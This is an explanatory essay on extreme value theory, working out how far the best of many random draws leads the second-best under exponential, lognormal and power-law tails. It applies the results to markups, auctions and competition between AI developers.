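# The lead of the best discovery over the second-best under thin and heavy tails

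## Discoveries as random draws and the kinds of tail they come from

Suppose a thousand research teams search independently for the same thing, and each comes back with one result. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest of many random numbers, gives a way to work out how far ahead of the second-best result the best is likely to be.

Economists already use the expected gap between the best and second-best of n random draws. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, studied markets in which each buyer picks the product that suits them best. They found that with many sellers, the markup a seller can charge is proportional to this gap. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bidder's valuation, the winner gains the difference between the two highest valuations.

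In AI, the gap bears on whether one developer or country could get so far ahead that its rivals could neither catch up nor resist, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI forecaster quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that a lead of a few months would be enough if AI improves very fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that very advanced AI might give its owner this advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals only slightly behind. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early economic lead lasts and when it fades. These leads are measured in months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year from March 2023, and no later model for much more than three months. The lead between two draws is a difference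 in quality, and a large lead in quality need not be a long-lasting one.

### Draws, leads and tails

A draw is one research result, treated as a random number that measures its size or quality. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of economic growth, productivity is the largest of many draws, because an economy uses only the best idea it has found. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, keeps that assumption and treats ideas as recipes made from existing ingredients. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most such recipes would be like chicken ice cream. Bad recipes do no harm in this model, since nobody has to use them.

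The n draws, sorted from largest to smallest, are M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. A spacing is the difference between two neighbours in this order. The lead is the top spacing, M₁ − M₂, and has the same units as the draws. The relative lead is the lead divided by the best draw, (M₁ − M₂)/M₁. If the best result scores 50 and the next scores 40, the lead is 10 and the relative lead is 0.2. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the lead to 100 but keep the relative lead at 0.2.

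The tail, which is the probability T(x) that a single draw exceeds x for large x, determines the size of the lead. Heights and incomes have very different tails. As Nair, Wierman and Zwart point out in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, one is much more likely to meet someone with ten times the average income than someone with ten times the average height.

Now take the thousand teams, with one draw each, and let the draws come from one of three distributions:

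- (a) an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose tail is T(x) = e^(−x);
- (b) a power law with tail index α = 2 and minimum 1, whose tail is T(x) = x^(−2);
- (c) a power law with tail index α = 0.5 and minimum 1, whose tail is T(x) = x^(−0.5), or one over the square root of x.

The tail index is the exponent α in a tail that falls roughly as x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. A draw above 2 is fairly common under all three distributions, with a probability of 14 per cent under the exponential, 25 per cent under the power law with α = 2, and 71 per cent under the power law with α = 0.5. A draw above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 draws under the exponential, once in 100 under the power law with α = 2, and about once in three under the power law with α = 0.5.

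The set-up assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, which is a rather strong idealisation for research. Teams read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and a team with a hundred times the budget presumably has better odds than the rest. Mild dependence matters little. Sabhapandit (2019) explains in *Extremes and Records* that if each draw is correlated with only a few others, one can divide the draws into blocks longer than the range of the correlation, take the best of each block, and treat those block winners as independent.

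There is no general theory of extremes for strongly dependent draws, only a handful of solved cases (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*). One of these is the random walk, where each position equals the previous position plus a new random step, so all later positions share the early steps. A field in which every team builds on everyone's earlier results is probably more like a random walk than a series of independent draws. The results for independent draws are a baseline for such a field, but they may not describe it accurately.

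### The "1 in n" rule for the best draw

The best of n draws is at most x only if every one of the n draws is, so

P(M₁ ≤ x) = (1 − T(x))ⁿ.

On average, n·T(x) of the draws exceed x. If this number is large, at least one draw almost certainly exceeds x, and if it is tiny, almost certainly none does. The best draw therefore tends to be near the value of x at which n·T(x) is about 1. A single draw exceeds that value with probability 1/n, or one in a thousand when there are a thousand teams. Gabaix and colleagues informally call it the "typical" value of the maximum.

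Jones proves that, for large n, n·T(M₁) behaves like an exponential random number with mean 1, where T(M₁) is the chance that one fresh draw would beat the current best. This holds for every continuous distribution, thin-tailed or heavy-tailed, with or without a ceiling. The product n·T(M₁) is at least m exactly when the best draw is no higher than the value that a single draw exceeds with probability m/n. All n draws stay at or below that value with probability (1 − m/n)ⁿ, which tends to e^(−m) as n grows.

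The average follows more directly from symmetry. Each of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). Jones compares this to weather records, where the chance that today sets a new record after K days of observations is about 1/K if the climate has no trend.

With a thousand draws from any distribution, the chance that a new draw would beat the best lies between roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330 nine times out of ten. The quality that corresponds to a given chance depends on the tail. The value that one draw in a thousand exceeds is ln 1000, or about 6.9, for the exponential, about 32 for the power law with α = 2, and a million for the power law with α = 0.5. Nine times out of ten, the best draw falls between 5.8 and 9.9 for the exponential, and between about 110,000 and 380 million for the power law with α =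 0.5.

### Three limit laws

As n grows, the best draw M₁ tends to get larger. To see the shape of its distribution, we subtract a number aₙ and divide by a number bₙ, which gives (M₁ − aₙ)/bₙ. For most familiar distributions, we can choose aₙ and bₙ so that the distribution of this rescaled maximum approaches a fixed shape, much as the distribution of the average of many draws, suitably rescaled, approaches the normal curve. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko in 1943, established that only three families of shape are possible.

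The Gumbel law, exp(−e^(−z)), is the limit for exponential draws. For large n, (1 − e^(−x))ⁿ is very close to exp(−n·e^(−x)), which equals exp(−e^(−(x − ln n))). This gives aₙ = ln n and bₙ = 1, so the best of n exponential draws is ln n plus a random amount whose distribution hardly changes with n.

For power laws, the limit is the Fréchet law, exp(−z^(−α)) for positive z. The same step gives exp(−n·x^(−α)), and dividing the best draw by n^(1/α) removes the n. So the best of n power-law draws is n^(1/α) times a random factor whose distribution hardly changes with n.

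The Weibull law, exp(−(−z)^β) for negative z, applies to distributions with a ceiling, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

Sabhapandit gives a short argument for why there are only three limiting shapes. If we divide a large number of draws into k equal batches, the best draw overall is the best of the k batch winners. If the winners' distribution has settled into a shape F, then the best of k draws from F must have the shape F again, apart from a shift and a stretch. That is, F(z)^k = F(cz + d) for every k, with constants c and d that depend on k. The solutions are the Gumbel law, which needs only a shift, and the Fréchet law and (for draws with a ceiling) the Weibull law, which need a stretch.

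Increasing the number of teams tenfold adds about 2.3 to the best exponential draw, however many teams there were before. Under the power law with α = 2, the same increase multiplies the best draw by about 3.2.

Some distributions have no limit of this kind. Jones works through the log-Pareto distribution, in which the logarithm of a draw follows a power law. Its tail is so heavy that shifting and rescaling the maximum cannot make it converge to a limiting distribution without taking logarithms first. Even where a limit exists, convergence can be extremely slow, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that the limit laws are very hard to see in simulations and experiments.

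### Thin tails, the Gumbel class and finite means

A distribution belongs to the Gumbel class if its rescaled maximum tends to the Gumbel law, and to the Fréchet class if it tends to the Fréchet law. The Gumbel class includes some heavy-tailed distributions, and a heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite mean.

A tail is thin if it falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−μx), and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, however small the rate μ. Nair and colleagues use this definition but caution that people from five different fields would probably give five different ones. Some use "heavy" only for power laws, and others use it for distributions with infinite variance.

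The lognormal distribution, the distribution of a number whose logarithm is normal, has a heavy tail but belongs to the Gumbel class. Its tail is heavy because it falls roughly as e^(−(ln x)²/2), and (ln x)² grows more slowly than any multiple of x. The best lognormal draw is e raised to the power of the best normal draw. The best of n normal draws is approximately aₙ + bₙZ, where Z follows the Gumbel law and bₙ shrinks slowly, as 1/√(2 ln n). Once bₙ is small, e^(aₙ + bₙZ) is close to e^(aₙ)·(1 + bₙZ), which is a shifted and stretched copy of Z. With a thousand draws bₙ is still about 0.3, so the approximation is rough.

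The same does not hold for exponential draws, because their bₙ stays at 1. Raising e to the power of an exponential draw produces a power law, and the maximum follows the Fréchet law. Conversely, *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) includes the general result that the logarithm of a Fréchet-class variable is in the Gumbel class. For a power law with minimum 1, the logarithm is exactly exponential, with mean 1/α. The same discoveries can therefore have a power-law tail when one measures their quality and a thin tail when one measures the logarithm of their quality.

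A heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite or an infinite mean. A power law with minimum 1 has mean α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and an infinite mean otherwise. The power law with α = 2 is heavy-tailed and in the Fréchet class, and it has a mean of 2 but infinite variance. With α = 0.5, the average of the draws keeps growing as more draws are added. Positive draws from the Gumbel class always have a finite mean.

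| Distribution | Tail | Limit law | Mean | Value that 1 draw in 1,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | thin | Weibull | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Standard normal | thin | Gumbel | 0 | 3.1 |
| (a) Exponential, mean 1 | thin | Gumbel | 1 | 6.9 |
| Standard lognormal | heavy | Gumbel | 1.65 | 22 |
| (b) Power law, α = 2 | heavy | Fréchet | 2 | 32 |
| (c) Power law, α = 0.5 | heavy | Fréchet | infinite | 1,000,000 |

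Gabaix and colleagues order distributions in much this way by a single number γ, the shape parameter, which is 1/α for a power law and 0 throughout the Gumbel class. (They call γ itself the tail index, a frequent source of confusion, since a larger γ means a heavier tail and a larger α a thinner one.)

The limit laws describe what happens as n goes to infinity, and they may not be accurate at a thousand draws. With that many draws, the typical best result is 22 for the lognormal and 32 for the power law with α = 2, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from a single contest. With a million draws, the typical best results are 116 and 1,000.

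## The lead under thin tails and in the rest of the Gumbel class

For exponential draws, the exact distribution of the lead follows from memorylessness, the property that the excess of a draw over any value s it has exceeded has the same exponential distribution whatever s is. If a draw exceeds s, the chance that it exceeds s by more than t is e^(−(s+t))/e^(−s) = e^(−t), which is also the chance that a fresh draw exceeds t.

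### Exponential draws and Rényi's representation

The lead among n exponential draws with mean 1 can be found by working up from the smallest draw. The smallest exceeds x only if all n do, which has probability e^(−nx), so it is exponential with mean 1/n. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amounts by which the other n − 1 draws exceed the smallest behave like n − 1 new exponential draws with mean 1. The smallest of these excesses is the gap between the smallest and second-smallest draws, and it has mean 1/(n − 1). The next gap has mean 1/(n − 2), and so on. The last gap is the lead of the best draw over the second-best, and it is exponential with mean 1.

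This result, called Rényi's representation after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, is that the spacings of n exponential draws are independent exponential numbers with means 1/n, 1/(n − 1), …, 1/2, 1. Koski's *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables* also proves it from the joint density of the sorted draws, which is n! times e to the power of minus their sum. Call the smallest draw S₁ and the spacings above it S₂, S₃ and so on up to the lead, Sₙ. The sum of the draws is then nS₁ + (n − 1)S₂ + … + Sₙ, because every draw includes S₁ but only the best draw includes the lead. The density therefore splits into n factors, one for each spacing, so the spacings are independent.

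In running example (a), with a thousand teams, the expected best draw is the sum of all the expected spacings, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. The second-best lacks the first term, so its expected value is about 6.5, and the expected lead is 1. With ten teams, the expected best and second-best are 2.9 and 1.9. With a million, they are 14.4 and 13.4. (The expected best is about 0.58 above ln n, the value that one draw in n exceeds, because the distribution of the best draw is skewed upwards.)

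The lead varies a good deal around its mean. It exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so it is below 0.69 in half of all contests and above 3 in 5% of them. It is independent of the second-best draw, so if the second-best of a thousand teams scored 10 instead of 6.5, the expected lead would still be 1. The lead does correlate with the best draw, at about 0.78, because the best draw is the second-best draw plus the lead.

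The lead is the widest gap in the whole ranking only 52 per cent of the time, as Henze (2026) calculated in *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers*. In 21 per cent of cases, the widest gap is between the second-best and third-best draws. These are limits for large n, but the probabilities for ten draws are almost the same.

### A formula for the expected lead

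The argument from memorylessness works only for the exponential. For other distributions, consider the values of x that lie between the second-best and the best draw. These are the values that exactly one draw exceeds. For a given x this happens with probability n·T(x)·(1 − T(x))^(n−1), so the average length of the stretch between the top two draws is

expected lead = ∫ n·T(x)·(1 − T(x))^(n−1) dx.

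Let f be the density, the probability per unit of length near x. The best draw has density n·f(x)·(1 − T(x))^(n−1), so the integral is also the average of T(M₁)/f(M₁). Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2015), in *Online Appendix to "The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms"*, prove this identity using integration by parts. For the exponential, T and f are both e^(−x), so their ratio is always 1, and the expected lead is again 1 for every n.

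When n is large, the best draw is usually near b, the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. At that point T/f equals 1/(n·f(b)). Proposition 2 of Gabaix and colleagues turns this into a general approximation:

expected lead ≈ Γ(1 − γ) / (n·f(b)).

Here γ is the shape parameter and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The approximation requires a finite mean and γ below 1, and its relative error approaches zero as n grows. In the Gumbel class, γ is 0 and the numerator is Γ(1) = 1, so the expected lead is approximately 1/(n·f(b)).

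Gabaix and colleagues also give a short argument for the form of this expression. A new draw beats the best of n draws with average probability 1/(n + 1), and the second-best with average probability 2/(n + 1). The best should therefore be near the value that a draw exceeds with probability 1/n, and the second-best near the value that a draw exceeds with probability 2/n. A draw falls between these two values with probability 1/n. Since the density there is about f(b), the distance between them must be about 1/(n·f(b)).

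The density is not quite constant over that stretch, so the argument does not prove the formula. For exponential draws, the two values are ln 2, or about 0.69, apart, whereas the expected lead is 1. The rough argument explains why the lead depends on 1/(n·f(b)), but getting the constant right requires the full proof.

Kreider (2026), in *A Spacing Estimator*, derived the same expression without the gamma factor and compared it with 100 million simulated samples. It was exact for exponential draws and for draws from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with exponential tails. For other distributions it was off by up to 20 per cent in the tails. For a power law with α = 4 it was up to 18 per cent too low, and Kreider looked for a correction but found none. For the top spacing, the gamma factor appears to be that correction, because Γ(3/4) is about 1.225 and leaving it out makes the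 answer 18 per cent too low.

### Constant, shrinking and growing leads

The best of n exponential draws is ln n plus a Gumbel-distributed amount, and its expected lead is constant. This is not true of every distribution in the Gumbel class. The expected lead levels off at a positive value only if T(x)/f(x) does so for large x, so the tail has to be close to exponential.

Draws from the logistic distribution and from the Gumbel distribution itself meet this condition. Kreider's exact results give an expected lead of n/(n − 1) for n logistic draws and n·ln(n/(n − 1)) for n Gumbel draws. These leads are 1.11 and 1.05 with ten draws, and both are within about 0.001 of 1 with a thousand.

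For the normal distribution, T(x)/f(x) is roughly 1/x for large x. The best of n normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n), so the expected lead is roughly 1/√(2 ln n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the lognormal, T(x)/f(x) is roughly x/ln x. The best of n lognormal draws is roughly e^√(2 ln n), so the expected lead is roughly e^√(2 ln n)/√(2 ln n), which grows without limit but more slowly than any positive power of n.

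Evaluating the integral for the expected lead numerically gives the following values, with the uniform distribution added for comparison.

| Distribution | Expected lead, n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | As n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | falls as 1/(n + 1) |
| Standard normal | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 | falls as 1/√(2 ln n) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant |
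| Standard lognormal | 2.6 | 7.6 | 26 | grows without limit |

The approximations in the last column vary in accuracy. With a thousand normal draws, 1/√(2 ln n) is 0.27, close to the true 0.29. With a thousand lognormal draws, e^√(2 ln n)/√(2 ln n) is 11, about 45 per cent above the true 7.6. For the same draws, 1/(n·f(b)) is closer, at 6.5, but still 14 per cent too low.

The Gumbel class also contains distributions with thinner or heavier tails than these three. Gabaix and colleagues include one with an upper bound of 1 and the tail T(x) = e^(−x/(1−x)). Its expected lead falls as 1/(ln n)², faster than for the normal but far more slowly than for the uniform, which has the same upper bound. With a thousand draws, the expected lead is about 0.015.

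The tail T(x) = e^(−√x) is heavy, and its expected lead has a simple exact formula. Draws with this tail are squares of exponential draws. If the two best exponential draws are E₂ + L and E₂, their squares differ by 2E₂L + L². The exponential lead L is independent of E₂, L averages 1, and L² averages 2. The expected lead among n draws is therefore 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is about 15 for a thousand draws and 29 for a million.

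### A growing lead and a falling relative lead

For the lognormal, the lead grows as n increases, while the relative lead falls. A lognormal draw is e raised to the power of a normal draw, so the ratio of the best lognormal draw to the second-best is e raised to the power of the normal lead. The normal lead shrinks as n increases, so this ratio falls towards 1. When the normal lead is at its average, the best lognormal draw is 1.7 times the second-best with ten draws, 1.3 times with a thousand and 1.2 times with a million. The lead still grows because the draws themselves increase fast enough to outweigh the falling ratio.

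The average relative lead for the lognormal is 0.36 with ten draws, 0.23 with a thousand and 0.17 with a million. If a research field's results followed this distribution, the absolute gap in quality between first and second place could therefore keep growing as results accumulated, even as it shrank in percentage terms.

*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of online experiments, gives a way to compare how fast the relative lead falls. It models a video platform that shows each viewer the best match among n candidate videos, and calculates the share of the best match's quality that the viewer loses if only a fraction p of the videos remain. This loss is about ln(1/p)/ln n when match quality is exponential, about half that when it is normal, and about σ·ln(1/p)/√(2 ln n) when it is lognormal, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of match quality.

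In the Gumbel class, thinning the pool lowers the expected best draw by about ln(1/p) times the expected lead, so dividing the losses by ln(1/p) gives approximate relative leads of 1/ln n for the exponential, 1/(2 ln n) for the normal and σ/√(2 ln n) for the lognormal. Halving the relative lead requires squaring the number of draws under the exponential or the normal, for example from a thousand teams to a million, and raising it to the fourth power under the lognormal, from a thousand teams to a trillion. Shen and colleagues conclude that, in the lognormal case, a larger platform does little in practice to reduce the loss.

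The relative lead also depends on σ, which is 1 for the standard lognormal. Doubling σ roughly doubles the relative lead when n is very large, so two fields with lognormal results and the same number of teams could still differ considerably in how far the winner is ahead.

### The shape of the lead

The lead is distributed around its average in the same way throughout the Gumbel class. Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2015) prove in *Spacings Around an Order Statistic* that the lead multiplied by n·f(b) tends to an exponential random variable with mean 1. This holds for the normal and lognormal as well as the exponential.

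This holds because every tail in the Gumbel class is approximately exponential over a suitable range. Let s = 1/(n·f(b)). For any fixed t and large n, a draw that exceeds b also exceeds b + ts with probability close to e^(−t). The few best draws all lie within a few multiples of s of b, so memorylessness holds approximately among them and Rényi's argument applies again.

By the same theorem, the gap between the second-best and third-best draws averages about s/2, the next gap about s/3, and so on, and all the gaps, including the lead, are independent in the limit. The average lead is therefore twice the average next gap, and the lead is larger than the next gap in two contests out of three. For power-law draws, the top gaps are not independent, even in the limit.

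An exponential distribution is very spread out, so a single lead is weak evidence about the tail. Nine times out of ten, the lead is between 0.05 and 3 times its average, a range of nearly a factor of 60. Among a thousand exponential draws with mean 1, the best wins by 3 units or more in one contest out of twenty, so even a lead that large is weak evidence of a heavy tail. A close runner-up doesn't rule out a lognormal tail either. Estimating the average lead with any precision requires many comparable contests, and the history of a single technology offers few.

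### Why more competitors barely reduce the winner's margin

In one market that Gabaix and colleagues analyse, n firms sell versions of the same product, the quality of each version is a random draw, and a buyer takes the one with the highest quality minus price. If the firms know the qualities when they set prices, the best firm can charge a markup equal to its lead, because the buyer would switch to the second-best firm if the markup were any higher.

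The firms may instead have to set their prices before they know which product the buyer prefers. Gabaix and colleagues show that, in the Gumbel class, the markup still equals the expected lead for large n. They also prove that γ is the elasticity of the markup, which means that when n is large, 1 per cent more firms changes the markup by about γ per cent. In the Gumbel class γ is 0, so adding competitors has little effect on the markup.

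With normal draws, increasing the number of firms from ten to a million reduces the expected lead from 0.54 to 0.20, or 37 per cent of its original value. For firms that set prices in advance, the paper reports that the markup falls to 32 per cent of its original value. The two percentages differ because markup and lead coincide only in the limit. In Cournot's model, where firms compete on quantity, the markup is inversely proportional to the number of firms, so the same increase would divide it by 100,000. With lognormal draws, the winner's margin would rise tenfold.

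The paper mentions some markets that seem to fit. Mutual funds, for example, charge more than 1 per cent of assets a year in most asset classes, even where hundreds of funds compete. But the model assumes that all firms are alike before the draws, and the economists describe their results as only suggestive for richer models. Investors' confusion about what they are buying could also explain high fees.

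The same arithmetic applies to research teams whose results are independent draws from the same distribution. If the quality of results is normally distributed, going from a thousand teams to a million raises the expected best result from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations and reduces the lead by less than a third. Halving the lead would take roughly a trillion teams. Having many teams therefore doesn't make the lead negligible unless quality has a hard ceiling that many of them can approach.

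## The lead under power-law tails

When quality follows a power law, adding teams increases the expected lead but leaves the relative lead unchanged. Both results follow from taking logarithms, which turns power-law draws into exponential ones.

### The ratio of the best draw to the second-best

The logarithm of a power-law draw with minimum 1 and tail T(x) = x^(−α) is exponential with mean 1/α, because it exceeds y with probability T(e^y) = e^(−αy). By Rényi's representation, the lead among n exponential draws has the same distribution as a single draw, whatever n is. The lead in logarithms is ln M₁ − ln M₂, which is the logarithm of the ratio M₁/M₂. For any r of at least 1, therefore,

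P(M₁/M₂ > r) = e^(−α·ln r) = r^(−α).

This formula does not depend on the number of draws. With α = 2, the best result is more than twice the second-best in a quarter of contests, whether ten teams compete or a million.

The same law can be derived without logarithms. If the second-best draw is s, we know only that the best draw exceeds s, so it exceeds rs with probability T(rs)/T(s) = r^(−α). This argument also covers distributions that follow a power law only for large values, because with many draws s is almost certainly large. Klebanov, Kakosyan and Karlova (2016), in *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails*, proved under mild conditions on the density that the probability that the second-best draw is at most a fraction κ of the best tends to κ^α as n grows.

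Setting r^(−α) equal to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/α). The textbook *Theory of Financial Risk* derives the same figure with a rougher argument. The k-th best of n draws should be near the value that k draws in n exceed, which is (n/k)^(1/α), so the best should be about 2^(1/α) times the second-best. With a thousand draws and α = 2, the top four should be near 32, 22, 18 and 16. With α = 0.5, they should be near 1,000,000, 250,000, 111,000 and 62,500.

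To find the average relative lead, we need the average of M₂/M₁. This ratio is at most u with probability u^α, so its average is α/(1 + α), and the average relative lead is 1/(1 + α). The table gives these averages for four values of α, along with the expected leads derived below.

| Tail index α | Median of best/second-best | Chance that the best is more than twice the second-best | Average relative lead | Expected lead, n = 1,000 | Expected lead, n = 1,000,000 |
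|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 71% | 0.67 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 1.41 | 25% | 0.33 | 28 | 886 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 4.5 | 45 |

The ratio varies widely from one contest to the next. Nine times out of ten it lies between 1.03 and 4.5 for α = 2, and between 1.1 and 400 for α = 0.5, so a winner three times as good as the runner-up is compatible with either tail. The logarithm of the ratio is exponential with mean 1/α, so its average over many contests estimates 1/α, but reducing the error to about 10 per cent takes around a hundred contests. Klebanov and colleagues caution that their law holds in the limit, so ratios from finite samples need not reveal the true α.

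Further down the ranking, the ratios move closer to 1. Rényi's representation, applied to the logarithms, gives P(M₂/M₃ > r) = r^(−2α), so for α = 2 the median ratio of second to third is 1.19. The ratios are independent, but the gaps in quality are not, because each gap equals the lower draw times (ratio − 1). A high second-best draw therefore tends to go with a wide lead.

### The growth of the expected lead

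The expected lead is the average of T(M₁)/f(M₁), where f is the density. For a power law, f(x) = α·x^(−α−1), so T(x)/f(x) = x/α. Whenever α is above 1, it follows that

expected lead = (expected best draw)/α.

The expected lead is exactly 1/α of the expected best for any number of draws from two upwards. Gabaix and colleagues note that the expected best is approximately Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α), so the expected lead also grows as n^(1/α). In running example (b), with α = 2 and a thousand teams, the expected best is Γ(1/2)·√1,000 ≈ 1.77 × 31.6 ≈ 56. The expected lead is half of this, about 28, and the expected second-best is also about 28.

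A hundred times as many teams would raise all three figures tenfold. For α = 3, the same increase multiplies them by about 4.6.

With a thousand draws, the expected lead is 7.6 for the lognormal and 4.5 for the power law with α = 3. With a million draws, it is 26 for the lognormal and 45 for the power law. The average relative leads are almost the same with a thousand draws, 0.23 for the lognormal and 0.25 for the power law, but with a million draws the lognormal's falls to 0.17 while the power law's is still 0.25. Data from contests of one size would therefore do little to distinguish the two distributions, but data from contests of very different sizes might distinguish them.

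When α is 1 or less, the expected lead is infinite. For example, when α = 1, the ratio of best to second-best exceeds 2 in half of all contests, 4 in a quarter and 8 in an eighth. Doubling the ratio halves the probability of exceeding it, so every doubling adds the same amount to the average, and the sum grows without limit. The second-best draw can still have a finite mean, which is exactly 1,000 when α = 1 and there are a thousand teams.

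Running example (c), with α = 0.5, therefore has no finite expected lead, but its typical values are finite. The typical best of a thousand draws is about a million, and the median ratio of the best to the second-best is 4. The median lead is roughly 1.3 million, and in one contest in ten the best draw is more than a hundred times the second-best. With ten times as many teams, the typical best and the typical lead both rise a hundredfold, while the median ratio stays at 4.

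No discovery has unlimited value, so a real power law must stop somewhere. *Theory of Financial Risk* describes distributions that follow a power law over a middle range and then fall off exponentially. The ratio law holds for them as long as the top draws stay within that range. If a tail with α = 2 turned exponential at around 1,000, the winner among a thousand teams would hardly ever exceed that value. With many more than a million teams, most winners would exceed it, and the relative lead would start to fall. For α below 1, the cut-off also makes the expected lead finite, but its size then depends mostly on where the cut-off lies, and that part of the tail has the fewest observations.

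### Half of the expected best, or a third of the best on average

For α = 2, the expected lead is half of the expected best draw, while the average relative lead is a third. The two figures differ because dividing the expected lead by the expected best draw gives more weight to contests with larger best draws. Suppose the top two draws are 10 and 9 in one contest and 100 and 50 in another. The relative leads are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The average lead is 25.5 and the average best draw is 55, a ratio of 0.46.

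The average relative lead, 1/(1 + α), counts every contest equally. The expected lead divided by the expected best, 1/α, gives more weight to contests with a very large winner, where the winner also tends to be further ahead. The second measure is therefore always larger, and the gap widens as the tail gets heavier. As α falls towards 1, the expected lead approaches the expected best, while the average relative lead rises only to a half.

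The mean relative lead, 1/(1 + α), and the median, 1 − 2^(−1/α), which is 0.29 for α = 2, both measure how far behind the runner-up usually is. A funder who pays for many contests and adds up the gains from having the best result instead of the second-best should use 1/α. The same figure applies to a seller in a large auction. If bidders' valuations follow a power law with α = 2 and the winner pays the second-highest valuation, the formulas of Gabaix and colleagues imply that the seller's expected revenue is half the expected highest valuation.

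### Markups set by the runner-up's cost

Economists use the ratio law to explain how much firms can charge above cost. *Plants and Productivity in International Trade* (Bernard, Eaton and colleagues, 2003) fits a model with many countries and imperfect competition to trade between the United States and 46 partners. *Understanding Markups in the Open Economy under Bertrand Competition* (De Blas and Russ, 2011) explains the model's pricing rule. Several firms can make the same good, and each draws its efficiency at random. The cheapest producer supplies the whole market, but it cannot charge more than the second-cheapest producer's cost without losing its customers.

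The markup here is price divided by cost. It equals the runner-up's cost divided by the winner's, which is the ratio of the best efficiency draw to the second-best when trade costs and wages are equal. Buyers can switch to other kinds of goods, which caps the markup. With the values that de Blas and Russ take from Bernard and colleagues (a tail index of 3.6 and an elasticity of substitution of 3.79), the cap is 1.36, or 36 per cent above cost. Without the cap, the ratio law would give a median markup of 1.21. About a third of winners are far enough ahead to charge the maximum markup.

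Below the cap, markups in this model follow a power law that does not depend on market structure. Entry by new firms or imports from abroad lowers costs and prices but leaves the distribution of markups unchanged. In the market that Gabaix and colleagues analyse, by contrast, the markup is a difference instead of a ratio. Under a power law with α = 2, a hundredfold increase in the number of firms raises that markup about tenfold. Both markups depend on the top two draws, the first through the relative lead and the second through the absolute lead.

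De Blas and Russ show that the independence from market structure requires either exact power-law draws or infinitely many rivals. For exact power-law draws, de Blas and Russ, in *Online Appendix to “Understanding Markups in the Open Economy”*, give a density for the ratio that does not contain the number of rivals. Their own model instead draws efficiencies from the Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail but a different shape at lower values. In the notation used here, n rivals then give

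P(M₁/M₂ > r) = n/(1 + (n − 1)·r^α).

The formula follows from the fact that if X is a Fréchet draw, X^(−α) is exponential. The largest X has the smallest X^(−α), so a given firm wins by more than a factor r if its X^(−α), multiplied by r^α, is still smaller than the smallest of the other n − 1. This has probability 1/(1 + (n − 1)·r^α). Any of the n firms could be the winner, so the total probability is n times this.

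As n grows, the formula approaches r^(−α). The winner's lead is larger with few rivals, because the second-best of two or three draws often comes from the body of the distribution rather than the tail. De Blas and Russ compare two rivals with twenty and find that the share of firms charging the maximum markup falls from one half to just over one third. At their cap, the formula gives 50 per cent for two rivals, 34 per cent for twenty and 33 per cent in the limit. Almost all the effect of competition on markups therefore comes from the first twenty or so firms.

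De Blas and Russ cite several empirical studies in which markups fell after countries opened to trade. The version with a fixed distribution of markups cannot reproduce this fall. In their model, costless trade among identical countries has the same effect on markups as pooling all their firms. Ten countries with two rivals each become a single market with twenty, and the share charging the maximum markup falls from 50 to 34 per cent. If each country already had twenty rivals, the same opening would change the share by only about one percentage point. The model can therefore explain a large fall in markups only where there were few domestic competitors before trade opened.

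The same calculation shows roughly how many teams a research contest needs for the ratio law to be accurate. With Fréchet draws and α = 2, the best result is more than twice the second-best 40 per cent of the time with two teams and 26 per cent of the time with twenty. The limit as the number of teams grows is 25 per cent. Other distributions with power-law tails may converge more slowly.

### Gaps in a random walk

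The ratio law still holds under some kinds of dependence between draws. For example, if a cheaper chip multiplies every team's result by the same factor, the lead changes but the ratio of best to second-best stays the same. A random walk is a much harder case.

Majumdar, Mounaix and Schehr (2013), in *Exact Statistics of the Gap and Time Interval Between the First Two Maxima*, studied the gap between the highest and second-highest positions of a random walk. Steps up and down are equally likely, and their sizes can have a power-law tail. As the number of steps n grows, the distribution of the gap approaches a fixed limit. For steps with tail index α below 2, the probability that the gap exceeds g falls as g^(−α). The average gap is finite for α above 1 and infinite for α below 1.

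The tail index thus has the same role as for independent draws, but the typical lead does not grow with n in the random walk. Among independent power-law draws, it grows as n^(1/α). The highest position in the random walk still grows at that rate, so the relative lead shrinks towards zero. Every position after a very large upward step starts from the new level, so the second-highest position usually includes the same step as the highest, whereas one huge value among independent draws does not raise the second-highest value.

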